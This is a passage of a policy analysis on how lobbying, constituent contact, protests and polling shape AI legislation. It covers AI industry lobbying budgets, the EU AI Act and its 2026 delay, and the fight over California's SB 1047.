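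The table also shows that stopping a policy is easier than passing one. Middle-income citizens prevailed in 63% of the cases where they opposed a change that the rich favored, but in only 26% of the cases where they wanted a change that the rich opposed.

### Legislators who misjudge their constituents

Legislators learn little from another hundred calls if they already know what their district thinks, but many don't know. In *Elite Political Ignorance*, Elmendorf and Wood reviewed research on candidates, legislators, party officials and campaign advisers, and reported that they tend to think their districts are more conservative than the districts really are.

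The same problem exists in Congress. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked roughly 100 senior congressional staff members to estimate support in their own districts or states for five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon emissions. Compared with estimates from large public surveys, their answers were often far off, and staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups were further off. But most of the staff approached did not respond, and the study can't establish that the contact caused the errors, because offices that already leaned that way may have met more of those groups.

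If ignorance is the problem, polling data should help. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

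The experiment covered one short session in one state, whose legislature had only 112 members across both chambers, so a few votes could change the estimate considerably. Legislators who received the data may also have shared it with colleagues who did not, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the effect. In 2014 Alexander Coppock published a reanalysis that put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate, but he later found a coding error. In the correction, *Information Spillovers* (2016), he concluded that there was not enough evidence that the information had changed the votes of legislators who received it only indirectly. The original result for those who received the data directly still stands.

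A larger and more recent attempt had far less success. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterward about what their constituents wanted. The dashboard covered long-running national controversies on which most politicians had already taken a side. Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico results had a better chance of changing votes because they arrived just before a vote on a proposal that few legislators could have polled on their own. A district poll on one clause of a bill, delivered the week before the vote, would come closer to those conditions than a poll showing that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, which is more like the dashboard.

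### Emails and phone calls

Bergan (2009), in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, tested whether messages from the public change votes. Working with advocacy groups in New Hampshire that wanted smoke-free workplaces, he randomly chose which state legislators their supporters would email about a bill. The emails raised support for the groups' position by roughly 20 percentage points. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, ran a similar experiment in Michigan and estimated that phone calls from constituents made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

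Those are large effects for something so cheap, and experiments in small legislatures can't measure them precisely. Michigan has 148 legislators. In a simple experiment that contacted half of them about an evenly divided bill, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points, so an estimate of 12 points would be compatible with anything from −4 to +28 points. Adjusting for party and past votes makes the estimate more precise, but these experiments are still much better evidence that contact can work than of how well it works. Researchers and journals are also more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, which would make the published effects too large on average.

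How each campaign reached legislators may also matter. Supporters in both experiments asked for a specific bill, which gave legislators an easy way to satisfy them. Legislators also learned from the campaigns what some constituents wanted and that those constituents cared enough to write or phone, whereas Butler and Nickerson's polling data conveyed only opinion. The experiments took place in different states and on different bills, so comparing their results can't show how much showing that effort added.

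### What a 12-point effect is worth in a chamber of 100

Suppose a chamber has 100 members, of whom 47 will certainly vote for a bill, 43 will certainly vote against it and 10 are undecided. The bill needs 51 votes, so it passes if at least 4 of the 10 vote for it. Without a campaign, each undecided member has a 30% chance of voting for the bill. A campaign that phones all 10 raises that chance by 12 points, to 42%.

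On average, the calls are worth 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 votes. If n is the number of undecided votes the bill needs and p is each undecided member's chance of voting yes, then its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summing over k from n to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 10. With n = 4, the chance of passing rises from 35% to 67%.

| Certain yes votes | Undecided votes needed | Chance of passing without calls | Chance of passing with calls |
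|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 7 of 10 | 1% | 7% |
| 47 | 4 of 10 | 35% | 67% |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 97% | Over 99% |

The same calls therefore nearly double the bill's chances in the middle row and do little in the others. If the true effect is only 4 points, which the experiments can't rule out, the middle row's chance rises to 46% instead of 67%.

This calculation assumes that the 10 members decide independently. They may instead all wait for the same party leader to take a position, and then persuading the leader would matter more than phoning each member. The calculation also assumes that nobody phones on the other side. An equally effective opposing campaign would return the odds to where they started, and each side might then need its campaign just to stay even.

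The 12-point estimate from Michigan is also hard to apply here because it is an average across all legislators, including those who had already made up their minds. In a chamber of 100, an average effect of 12 points would move 12 votes, but this chamber has only 10 undecided members. Either Michigan had many more persuadable legislators, or the calls worked less well than the estimate suggests. On a bill where party positions are fixed, the average effect could be close to zero even if every remaining undecided member listens to constituents.

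### Direct lobbying and access

*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that tested whether contact from professional lobbyists, rather than constituents, can move votes. Lobbyists contacted randomly selected legislators about particular bills, but this had no detectable effect on whether those legislators supported the bills.

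These experiments do not show that phone calls work and lobbying doesn't. They took place in different legislatures, on different bills, and a study with a small sample can miss a useful effect. A single extra contact is also much less than what a large company buys, which is years of acquaintance and a lobbyist who may once have worked for the committee. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and Yoshinaka, 2022) did find that legislators became more supportive when a lobbyist met them in a social setting.

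Lobbyists may work mostly with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mainly help allies get more done, by supplying research, draft text and political advice that an overworked office can't produce for itself. An experiment that only counts changed votes would miss that help. Few legislative offices have technical staff who understand AI, so this help may be the most valuable thing a lobbyist can offer, whether for a developer or a safety group.

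Lobbyists also need to get meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the organization told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors.

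That is strong evidence about access, because the requests were otherwise the same, but it doesn't show that the donors got what they asked for once they were there. Even taken together with the null results on lobbying, it leaves open whether the kind of access that money buys changes what legislators do, which no good experiment has tested.

Observational research suggests that spending more doesn't reliably produce a win. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington between 1999 and 2002. On most of them, policy did not change at all over a two-year Congress. Each side's resources were only weakly related to who won, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. The book adds that existing policy already reflects the outcome of earlier struggles, so a wealthy industry that spends heavily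 and sees no change in policy may be getting what it wants.

The advantage of the status quo helps opponents of a federal AI law, but also defenders of the state laws that preemption would override.

### How rain separates a protest from its causes

Protests are harder to study than phone calls because researchers can't randomly assign cities to hold them. Comparing places with large and small protests is misleading because public anger affects both the size of a protest and how people vote. A county that had a large protest might have changed its vote just as much without it.

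Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this. On April 15, 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people away from some of them, and since rain on one day has nothing to do with how angry a county is, it made those rallies smaller almost at random.

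Because wet and dry places differ in other ways, the researchers compared later outcomes in counties with a similar usual chance of rain, some of which happened to get rain on the day of the rallies. In a made-up example, the average rally draws 1,000 people in dry counties and 600 in wet ones, and at the next election the dry counties cast 2,000 more Republican votes each. If rain affected the election only by shrinking the rallies, 400 extra protesters produced 2,000 extra votes, or 5 votes each.

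The actual estimate was higher, at 7 to 14 additional Republican votes in the 2010 midterms for each additional protester. Representatives from places with good weather on the day of the rallies also voted more conservatively in Congress. Too few people attended the rallies to have produced this effect with their own votes. The likely channels are local organizing that started at the rallies, press coverage, and conversations with friends and neighbors.

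The method assumes that rain affected the result only by changing protest attendance, which is plausible for votes cast 19 months later. A more serious weakness is that neighboring counties tend to get rain together, so hundreds of counties may amount to a few dozen independent comparisons, and the true uncertainty can be larger than it looks. The Tea Party also had national media attention and a major party ready to absorb its supporters, and a small protest outside an AI company's office can't count on either.

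Protests can also turn voters against the protesters' cause. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 points in counties near nonviolent protests. But when he used rainfall to isolate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he estimated that they moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. He argues that this happened because violence shifted press coverage from civil rights to crime and public order.

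The estimates concern one conflict over race, and the range for 1968 is wide. Still, the difference between the two kinds of protest is relevant to any movement that reaches most people through the news. News coverage of a blocked road or a broken window may leave little space for the protesters' view of superintelligence, and most people's first impression of the cause would be the disruption.

### When attention favors the public

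Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, argues that companies have influence mainly when the public isn't paying attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters rarely care about such rules, while managers care a great deal, so politicians leave the subject to working groups and private negotiations, where managers have expertise that officials lack. When voters start to care about an issue, politicians can gain or lose votes on it, and the managers' expertise gives them less influence.

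On this account, a campaign contributes most by moving an issue out of working groups and into the news, even if it never changes a legislator's opinion. The argument rests on detailed comparisons of a few cases, and public attention was not randomly assigned in any of them. Scandals and financial crises attract attention, but they also give politicians separate reasons to act.

Evidence from the European Union is similar. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) examined 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business groups got less of what they wanted than citizen groups did, especially on contested proposals. One reason is that many European proposals added regulation, so business groups were trying to stop policies that the European Commission had already decided to pursue.

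The clearest European example of a mass campaign beating insiders is the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, an international treaty on intellectual property. Officials had negotiated it largely in private, and industries that depend on copyright supported it. After large street protests in early 2012, the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. Dür and Mateo (2014), in *Public Opinion and Interest Group Influence*, credit citizen groups that drew public attention to the treaty before its supporters had organized a public defense. The campaign's task was easier because it only had to block the treaty, which needed Parliament's consent.

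Such examples can't show that outside lobbying is better than inside lobbying in general, because groups choose their methods. A trade association with good contacts may see no need for a public campaign. A citizens' group may start one because officials won't meet it, or because a poll has just shown that the public agrees with it. The campaign may then fail because the cause was already hopeless, or succeed because it was already popular. Groups with the resources also use both methods at once. ControlAI, for example, combines emails from constituents to British members of Parliament with private briefings.

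Matsusaka's finding that media attention made no reliable difference is in some tension with Culpepper's argument, but the two may apply to different stages. Attention could determine whether politicians take an issue away from specialists, and then have little effect on how each member votes.

### From a state bill to Congress and AI

The experiments on constituent contact took place in legislatures whose members are unusually easy to reach. New Hampshire's lower house has 400 members, who each represent about 3,400 people and earn $100 a year. An email from a voter there may well be from someone the legislator has met. A member of the U.S. House represents about 760,000 people and has staff to sort and count messages, so fifty calls that might be memorable in New Hampshire might be routine in Washington.

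Roll-call votes also come late in the legislative process. The researchers could measure the effect of emails and calls because the legislatures voted on the bills. In Congress, where most AI bills have not come to a vote, a party leader may make the decision that matters. An ordinary member's constituents can't call that leader as the leader's own constituents. They can ask their representative to press the leader, but none of these experiments measured whether that works. The 2025 calls to senators over preemption are closer to the experiments because those callers had a definite vote to influence.

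AI rules also face different opposition from an anti-bullying law. No industry was prepared to spend tens of millions of dollars to defeat an anti-bullying law, but if a campaign for AI rules starts to work, AI companies can pay for their own calls and advertisements. A field experiment on one bill usually ends before opponents respond in this way.

An experiment can also miss how the effect changes when many campaigns use the same technique. Two hundred calls about AI stand out to a legislator's office the first time, but staff may discount them once five campaigns are organizing similar calls every month.

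The effects may be larger for AI because many legislators have no record on it to defend, and they can't infer a constituent's view from party as easily as they can on guns or abortion. More members may also be undecided than on an older issue. That makes legislators easier to persuade on early AI bills than on the long-running disputes on Kalla and Porter's dashboard, at least until party leaders tell their members what position to take.

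## Industry lobbying of officials, and the delay of the EU's AI Act

In 2025, 26% of federal lobbyists reported lobbying on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles, up from 11% in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 of them in *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one filing counts as much as one who worked on nothing else, so these figures measure how widespread AI lobbying is, not how much effort went into it.

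Spending figures can't show what the lobbying achieved either. We can judge that better in the European Union (EU), where campaign groups have published many of the companies' requests, because we can compare those requests with the law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and postponed an important part of it in 2026.

### Lobbying budgets in Washington

The largest sums come from companies that sell much more than AI. Between April and June 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Those three companies, together with Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, paid for 324 lobbyists. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent about the same in the next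 quarter, $5.9 million.

Companies more focused on AI spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing faster. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

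The three third-quarter figures add up to $5.8 million, but Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two companies use the lobbying law's. Different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they can't explain why two totals of the same filings differ. The watchdog may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

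All these sums cover every issue a company lobbies on. For the biggest firms, that includes content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes. The closest figure for AI alone is the almost $130 million that Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This figure is approximate because a lobbying firm reports one fee per client each quarter, however many subjects the work covered.

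Counts of organizations vary too. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found 774 that lobbied on AI in 2025 (Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*). Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000, partly because they included data centers and self-driving vehicles. Many of these organizations have little interest in safety rules for advanced models. For example, AI-focused defense firms spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 (Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026)), and many of these firms want military contracts.

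The filings also don't show which side a company took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company listing a bill may support it, oppose it or want one clause changed. Searches for words such as "data center" miss lobbyists who describe the same work as "energy infrastructure."

### The other side's budgets

Groups that want stricter rules have far fewer lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025. The other 18% includes universities, unions and advocacy groups, not all of which want stricter AI rules.

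Advocacy groups that work on AI policy typically spend no more than a few hundred thousand dollars a year on lobbying, according to OpenSecrets' analysis in Truthout. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition, reported $1.8 million in 2025, while the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund spent $50,000. Microsoft spent $10.1 million that year. All three totals cover lobbying on every issue, not just AI.

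Spending on mobilizing the public is harder to measure than spending on lobbying, because federal lobbying law doesn't require groups to disclose it. Irreplaceable's campaign to halt frontier AI has a seven-figure budget, or between $1 million and $10 million. Meta spends $1 million on federal lobbying in about two weeks and $10 million in about five months. A campaign can be useful with less money than lobbyists spend, since volunteers make calls for free, but it has to pay to reach those volunteers.

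Money for elections is much less one-sided, because Anthropic partly funds a network that supports candidates who favor regulation.

### What companies get for the money

Much of a lobbyist's work is explaining things. In 2024, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* described lobbyists briefing members and staff with slides and papers on how AI works. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said they were "pushing on an open door." Academics told the reporters they couldn't keep up, partly because companies have the best computers and researchers. A briefing that asks for nothing can still help the lobbyist later, when the same staff member needs someone to explain a clause.

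The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on the risks of advanced AI, used the same method. Its head of government relations, Varun Krovi, called answering technical questions "incredibly powerful" because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote. So a safety group can be useful to an office without a budget like Meta's, though it can visit fewer offices.

Some executives get access to officials that ordinary lobbyists can't. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI, where their advice can influence policy.

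Trade associations let companies lobby under a shared name. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had 91 lobbyists whose work included AI in 2025, more than any single company. An association can also ask for things that a member would rather not ask for itself.

Some companies lobby for rules. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China, so part of their lobbying spending goes toward opposing goals. OpenAI discussed both safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors in its talks with officials. That protection could help companies warn each other about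 dangerous model behavior, but it could also make it easier for them to coordinate against customers.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," since Anthropic has spent money in support of regulation. But companies that support regulation in general may still oppose specific rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accuses tech firms of publicly calling for regulation while privately resisting any rules on their most general models.

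### OpenAI's argument and the first drafts of the AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses and left most others alone. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to agree on the text.

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT didn't fit this plan well, because people can use it to write a poem or screen job applicants. Legislators had to decide whether the company that builds the model should have duties, or only the company that puts it to a risky use. Shortly before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI argued to EU officials that the law should regulate risky applications and not the technology, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Microsoft made the same argument to the Commission in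 March 2023. Such a law would have put most of the duties on their customers.

In late 2022 the Council proposed applying only some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, and left the Commission to work out the details later. PYMNTS reported that by early 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory had counted at least 565 meetings on the Act between business interests and members of Parliament.

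In March 2023, the two members of Parliament leading the work on the Act proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. They recorded 277 from January to mid-October, two-thirds with companies and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society groups. The text Parliament adopted in June no longer treated these systems as high-risk by default and instead created separate duties for the developers of "foundation models," which can be adapted to many uses.

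Corporate Europe Observatory considers this a success for the lobbying, and it probably was a partial one. But some members had their own objections. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said the March proposal would classify many harmless activities as high-risk. The developers also ended up with duties that weren't in the Commission's original proposal.

### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The final negotiations began in June 2023, and companies turned to the Commission and national governments. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured European capitals and said his company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply, though he later withdrew the threat. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles, in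 the same four-column layout that the negotiators used, so an official could copy a sentence from it straight into a draft.

About 150 European companies also objected, warning in an open letter that the rules would create a "critical productivity gap" with the United States, though they did not threaten to leave. One of the letter's organizers, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, a French AI company founded that May. He said the planned rules would in effect prevent Europe from having its own large language models.

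By late autumn, France, Germany and Italy were blocking binding rules on foundation models and wanted codes of conduct instead. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes this turnaround to lobbying by the big American firms. Those firms did want lighter rules, but France had its own reason to want them, since it hoped Mistral would become a European rival to OpenAI.

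*Byte by byte* concluded that big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping out stricter requirements for these models. But it came out before negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, and the companies' success looks more mixed in the final law.

| Request in 2023 | Who made it | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses | Google | Partly granted. The most capable models have extra duties, but all general-purpose models have some, whatever their use |
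| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly granted. Developers may test their own models, though the Commission can appoint outside experts |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Mostly granted |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google and Microsoft | Refused. Developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Limit notices about AI to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft and Google | Refused. Chatbots must tell users that they are AI unless it is obvious |
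| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | Mostly granted. Developers must document energy use |

The companies' access didn't get them everything they asked for. They did well on who checks their models, the issue that matters most to people worried about advanced AI, but badly on copyright, where copyright holders had their own lobbyists. The Act also places binding duties on developers of the most capable models, despite the three governments' opposition.

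### The Omnibus

The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and border control, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU technology laws. It moved the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have started, according to The National Law Review.

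Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the proposal with what the industry had requested. DigitalEurope, an association that includes the big American firms, wanted the high-risk duties to begin at least 12 months after technical standards came out. CCIA, another association, asked for a similar delay that covered more than those duties. Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act while it made "meaningful reforms." According to the training company AI CERTs, more than forty European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause, which the Commission refused in July 2025.

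The companies got a narrower delay than they had asked for. The Commission's proposal tied the start of the duties to standards and other support tools, but limited the delay to 16 months (Lewis Silkin (2025)). Under DigitalEurope's formula, the duties would never have started if the standards had never come out. If the standards had come out in June 2027, the formula would have started the duties in June 2028 at the earliest, six months after the Commission's latest date for uses such as hiring. The delay didn't apply to the duties on general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025.

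Another change in the Commission's proposal followed the industry's wishes more closely. Under the Act, a company could decide that its system in a high-risk field posed no significant risk, but then had to register it in a public database. Dot Europe, another association whose members include the big technology firms, asked for an exemption from registration. The Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that required it.

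There is no count of meetings on the Omnibus comparable to the counts for 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that the technology industry's annual lobbying budget in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. They also found that Meta had met far-right members of Parliament 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the previous one, and that the Omnibus was a main topic. But the current term began in 2024, so some of those meetings took place before the Omnibus existed.

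### Late standards, competitiveness and American pressure

The two groups say a lobbying campaign by the industry and the Trump administration has "clearly paid off." Similar wording shows that the Commission proposed things the industry wanted, but the Commission might have proposed them without being asked. The comparison also concentrates on requests that resemble the proposal, and a fairer one would include those the Commission refused, such as Meta's request for a pause. The groups say insurers, rather than technology companies, were probably decisive in weakening one of the privacy rules.

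The Commission itself cited the "challenge that the delay of standards and other support tools cause." The standards are technical documents that turn a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps a company can follow. A company that follows them can assume it complies with the law. Without them, it has to guess what a regulator will accept. Companies argued that they couldn't comply without clearer standards, according to a Reuters report relayed by HackerNoon.

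This is a strong rival explanation, because the standards were late and the Commission postponed the duties that depended most on them. It would also help explain why the Commission proposed a delay in November after refusing a pause in July, if officials had given up hope in between of having the standards ready. However, company experts help write the standards, so the industry may have influenced how long they took.

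The Commission's competitiveness agenda better explains why it wanted to remove the registration requirement. Late standards can't explain this, since entering a system in a database doesn't require a finished standard. The Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens across the EU by 25% and had already proposed similar packages on sustainability and defense, according to WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* (2025). It might well have cut some of the AI Act's paperwork without any help from Meta. But it still had to choose which paperwork to cut, and a lobbyist's list of suggestions is most useful for making that choice.

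The law firm CMS sides with the Commission. Its *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the aim as practical improvement, not deregulation, and says the proposal does not alter the political compromises behind the Act. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* adds that the duties stay the same. Both are right about most of the proposal, but a duty that starts in December 2027 does not protect someone whom a hiring system rejects earlier that year.

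Pressure from the United States government is the third rival explanation for the delay. In 2023 it sent European officials suggested edits to the Act, including weaker requirements for independent experts. In 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* lists the United States among the sources of pressure for the delay, though the Commission insisted that the changes were minor. American companies lobby their own government, which can then press Brussels on their behalf, so this explanation is not fully separate from industry lobbying.

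Some delay was therefore likely even without the industry's lobbying, since few governments want to enforce duties before anyone has written down how to meet them. Lobbying probably had more influence on the additional changes, such as the one to registration, and perhaps on the length of the delay. The evidence doesn't show more precisely how much influence it had.

### European opinion and the campaign against the delay

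There is little sign that public opinion played much part in the delay. KPMG's 2023 survey found broad support for AI regulation, but it was conducted before the delay was proposed. Some people who want strict rules might accept waiting 16 months for them, especially if they heard that the standards weren't ready. Others might see the wait as a trick, and we can't tell which group was larger without a poll that presented both arguments.

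Most of the visible opposition came from professional advocates. In a piece published by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Eva Simon argued that the Omnibus would give big tech "exactly what it has been lobbying for." Consumer and privacy groups also objected, as did the Social Democrats in Parliament. The Commission took public comments until January 29, 2026 (EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes*), but consultations mostly attract organizations that already follow the subject. There is no record of street protests like those that helped defeat the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2012.

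The Omnibus is a case of direct lobbying with little organized public pressure against it, on the kind of technical subject where Culpepper would expect business to do well. We can't tell from this case whether a mass campaign would have stopped the delay. Such a campaign would have had a harder task than the one in 2012, because Parliament's rejection of the trade agreement changed nothing for most people. If Parliament had rejected the Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have started within days, without the standards that companies needed to follow them. Opponents might have done better to accept a short delay and fight for the registration requirement, but it is hard to build a mass campaign around a database entry.

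## State laws on advanced AI in California, New York and elsewhere

Between 2024 and 2026, several American states considered similar AI bills, with very different results. California's governor vetoed one and signed a milder one a year later. New York passed a strict bill and then replaced most of its text, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. Illinois adopted an audit requirement that New York had dropped a few months earlier. Most Americans wanted more regulation throughout this period, so public support alone can't explain why the results differed.

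### What pollsters told Californians about SB 1047

California's SB 1047 aimed to keep people from using the most powerful AI models to carry out cyberattacks or create weapons of mass destruction, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, conduct audits and certify their compliance. It would also have made them partly liable for harm and required them to be able to turn off models under their control, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

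Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 77% in polls of Californians. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors caution, ran one of these polls (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). Another came from the polling firm Bold Decision, whose partner Adam Rosenblatt summarized it in a memo (*California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). After critics complained about earlier polls, AIPI wrote a third with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation (*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*).

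| Poll | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August 9–12, 2024 | A new state agency, fines for small startups, and companies leaving California, with no arguments in favor | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14, 2024 | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

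Bold Decision told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats," and did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. In the previous question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. Even so, fewer than half opposed the bill. The description was also misleading, since one of Governor Gavin Newsom's main complaints was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models.

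The American Prospect reported that, just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting a poll of likely voters in which more opposed the bill than supported it. This was probably the Bold Decision poll, though Rosenblatt's memo doesn't name a sponsor.

Supporters publicized favorable numbers too. The *California Likely Voter Survey* found 77% support, 55% of it strong. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. The organization had co-sponsored the bill and commissioned the poll. Most respondents could not vote for or against Newsom.

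The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball is the best evidence, because both sides had a say in the wording. It also suggests that support was soft. Respondents first supported the bill by 62% to 25%. They sided with its supporters by 54% to 28% after considering further arguments, and by 48% to 33% after seeing who was on each side. Among Democrats, 68% supported the bill at first, but only 50% agreed with its supporters on the last question, which listed Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, among the opponents. The later questions asked which side people agreed with more, so the drop may partly reflect the different wording. But it fits the worry that opinion on AI could change once voters learn where their own party's leaders stand.

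Poll results also differed on whether California should act. Bold Decision found that 51% preferred federal rules and 25% preferred state rules. In the AIPI poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only the federal government to act. A voter could easily prefer a federal law but still want a state law until Congress passes one.

### Opponents, amendments and the veto

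OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did many startups and investors. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), a joint letter from the software trade association and other groups, warned that the bill would damage innovation, California's economy and national security. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called it premature and said it would duplicate federal work. Several prominent California Democrats in Congress also raised concerns, according to The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules*. Newsom may have found them harder to ignore than a trade association because they were from his own party and had no product to protect.

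The Center for AI Safety, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and California's branch of a large service workers' union supported the bill. Anthropic wanted changes that would have made the bill less strict. AIPI's *Poll* found in August that 65% of Californians supported the bill as written.

Before a committee vote, legislators amended SB 1047 to put a nine-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of oversight, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that false descriptions of the bill influenced the final amendment. If so, opponents could have gained something even from inaccurate arguments.

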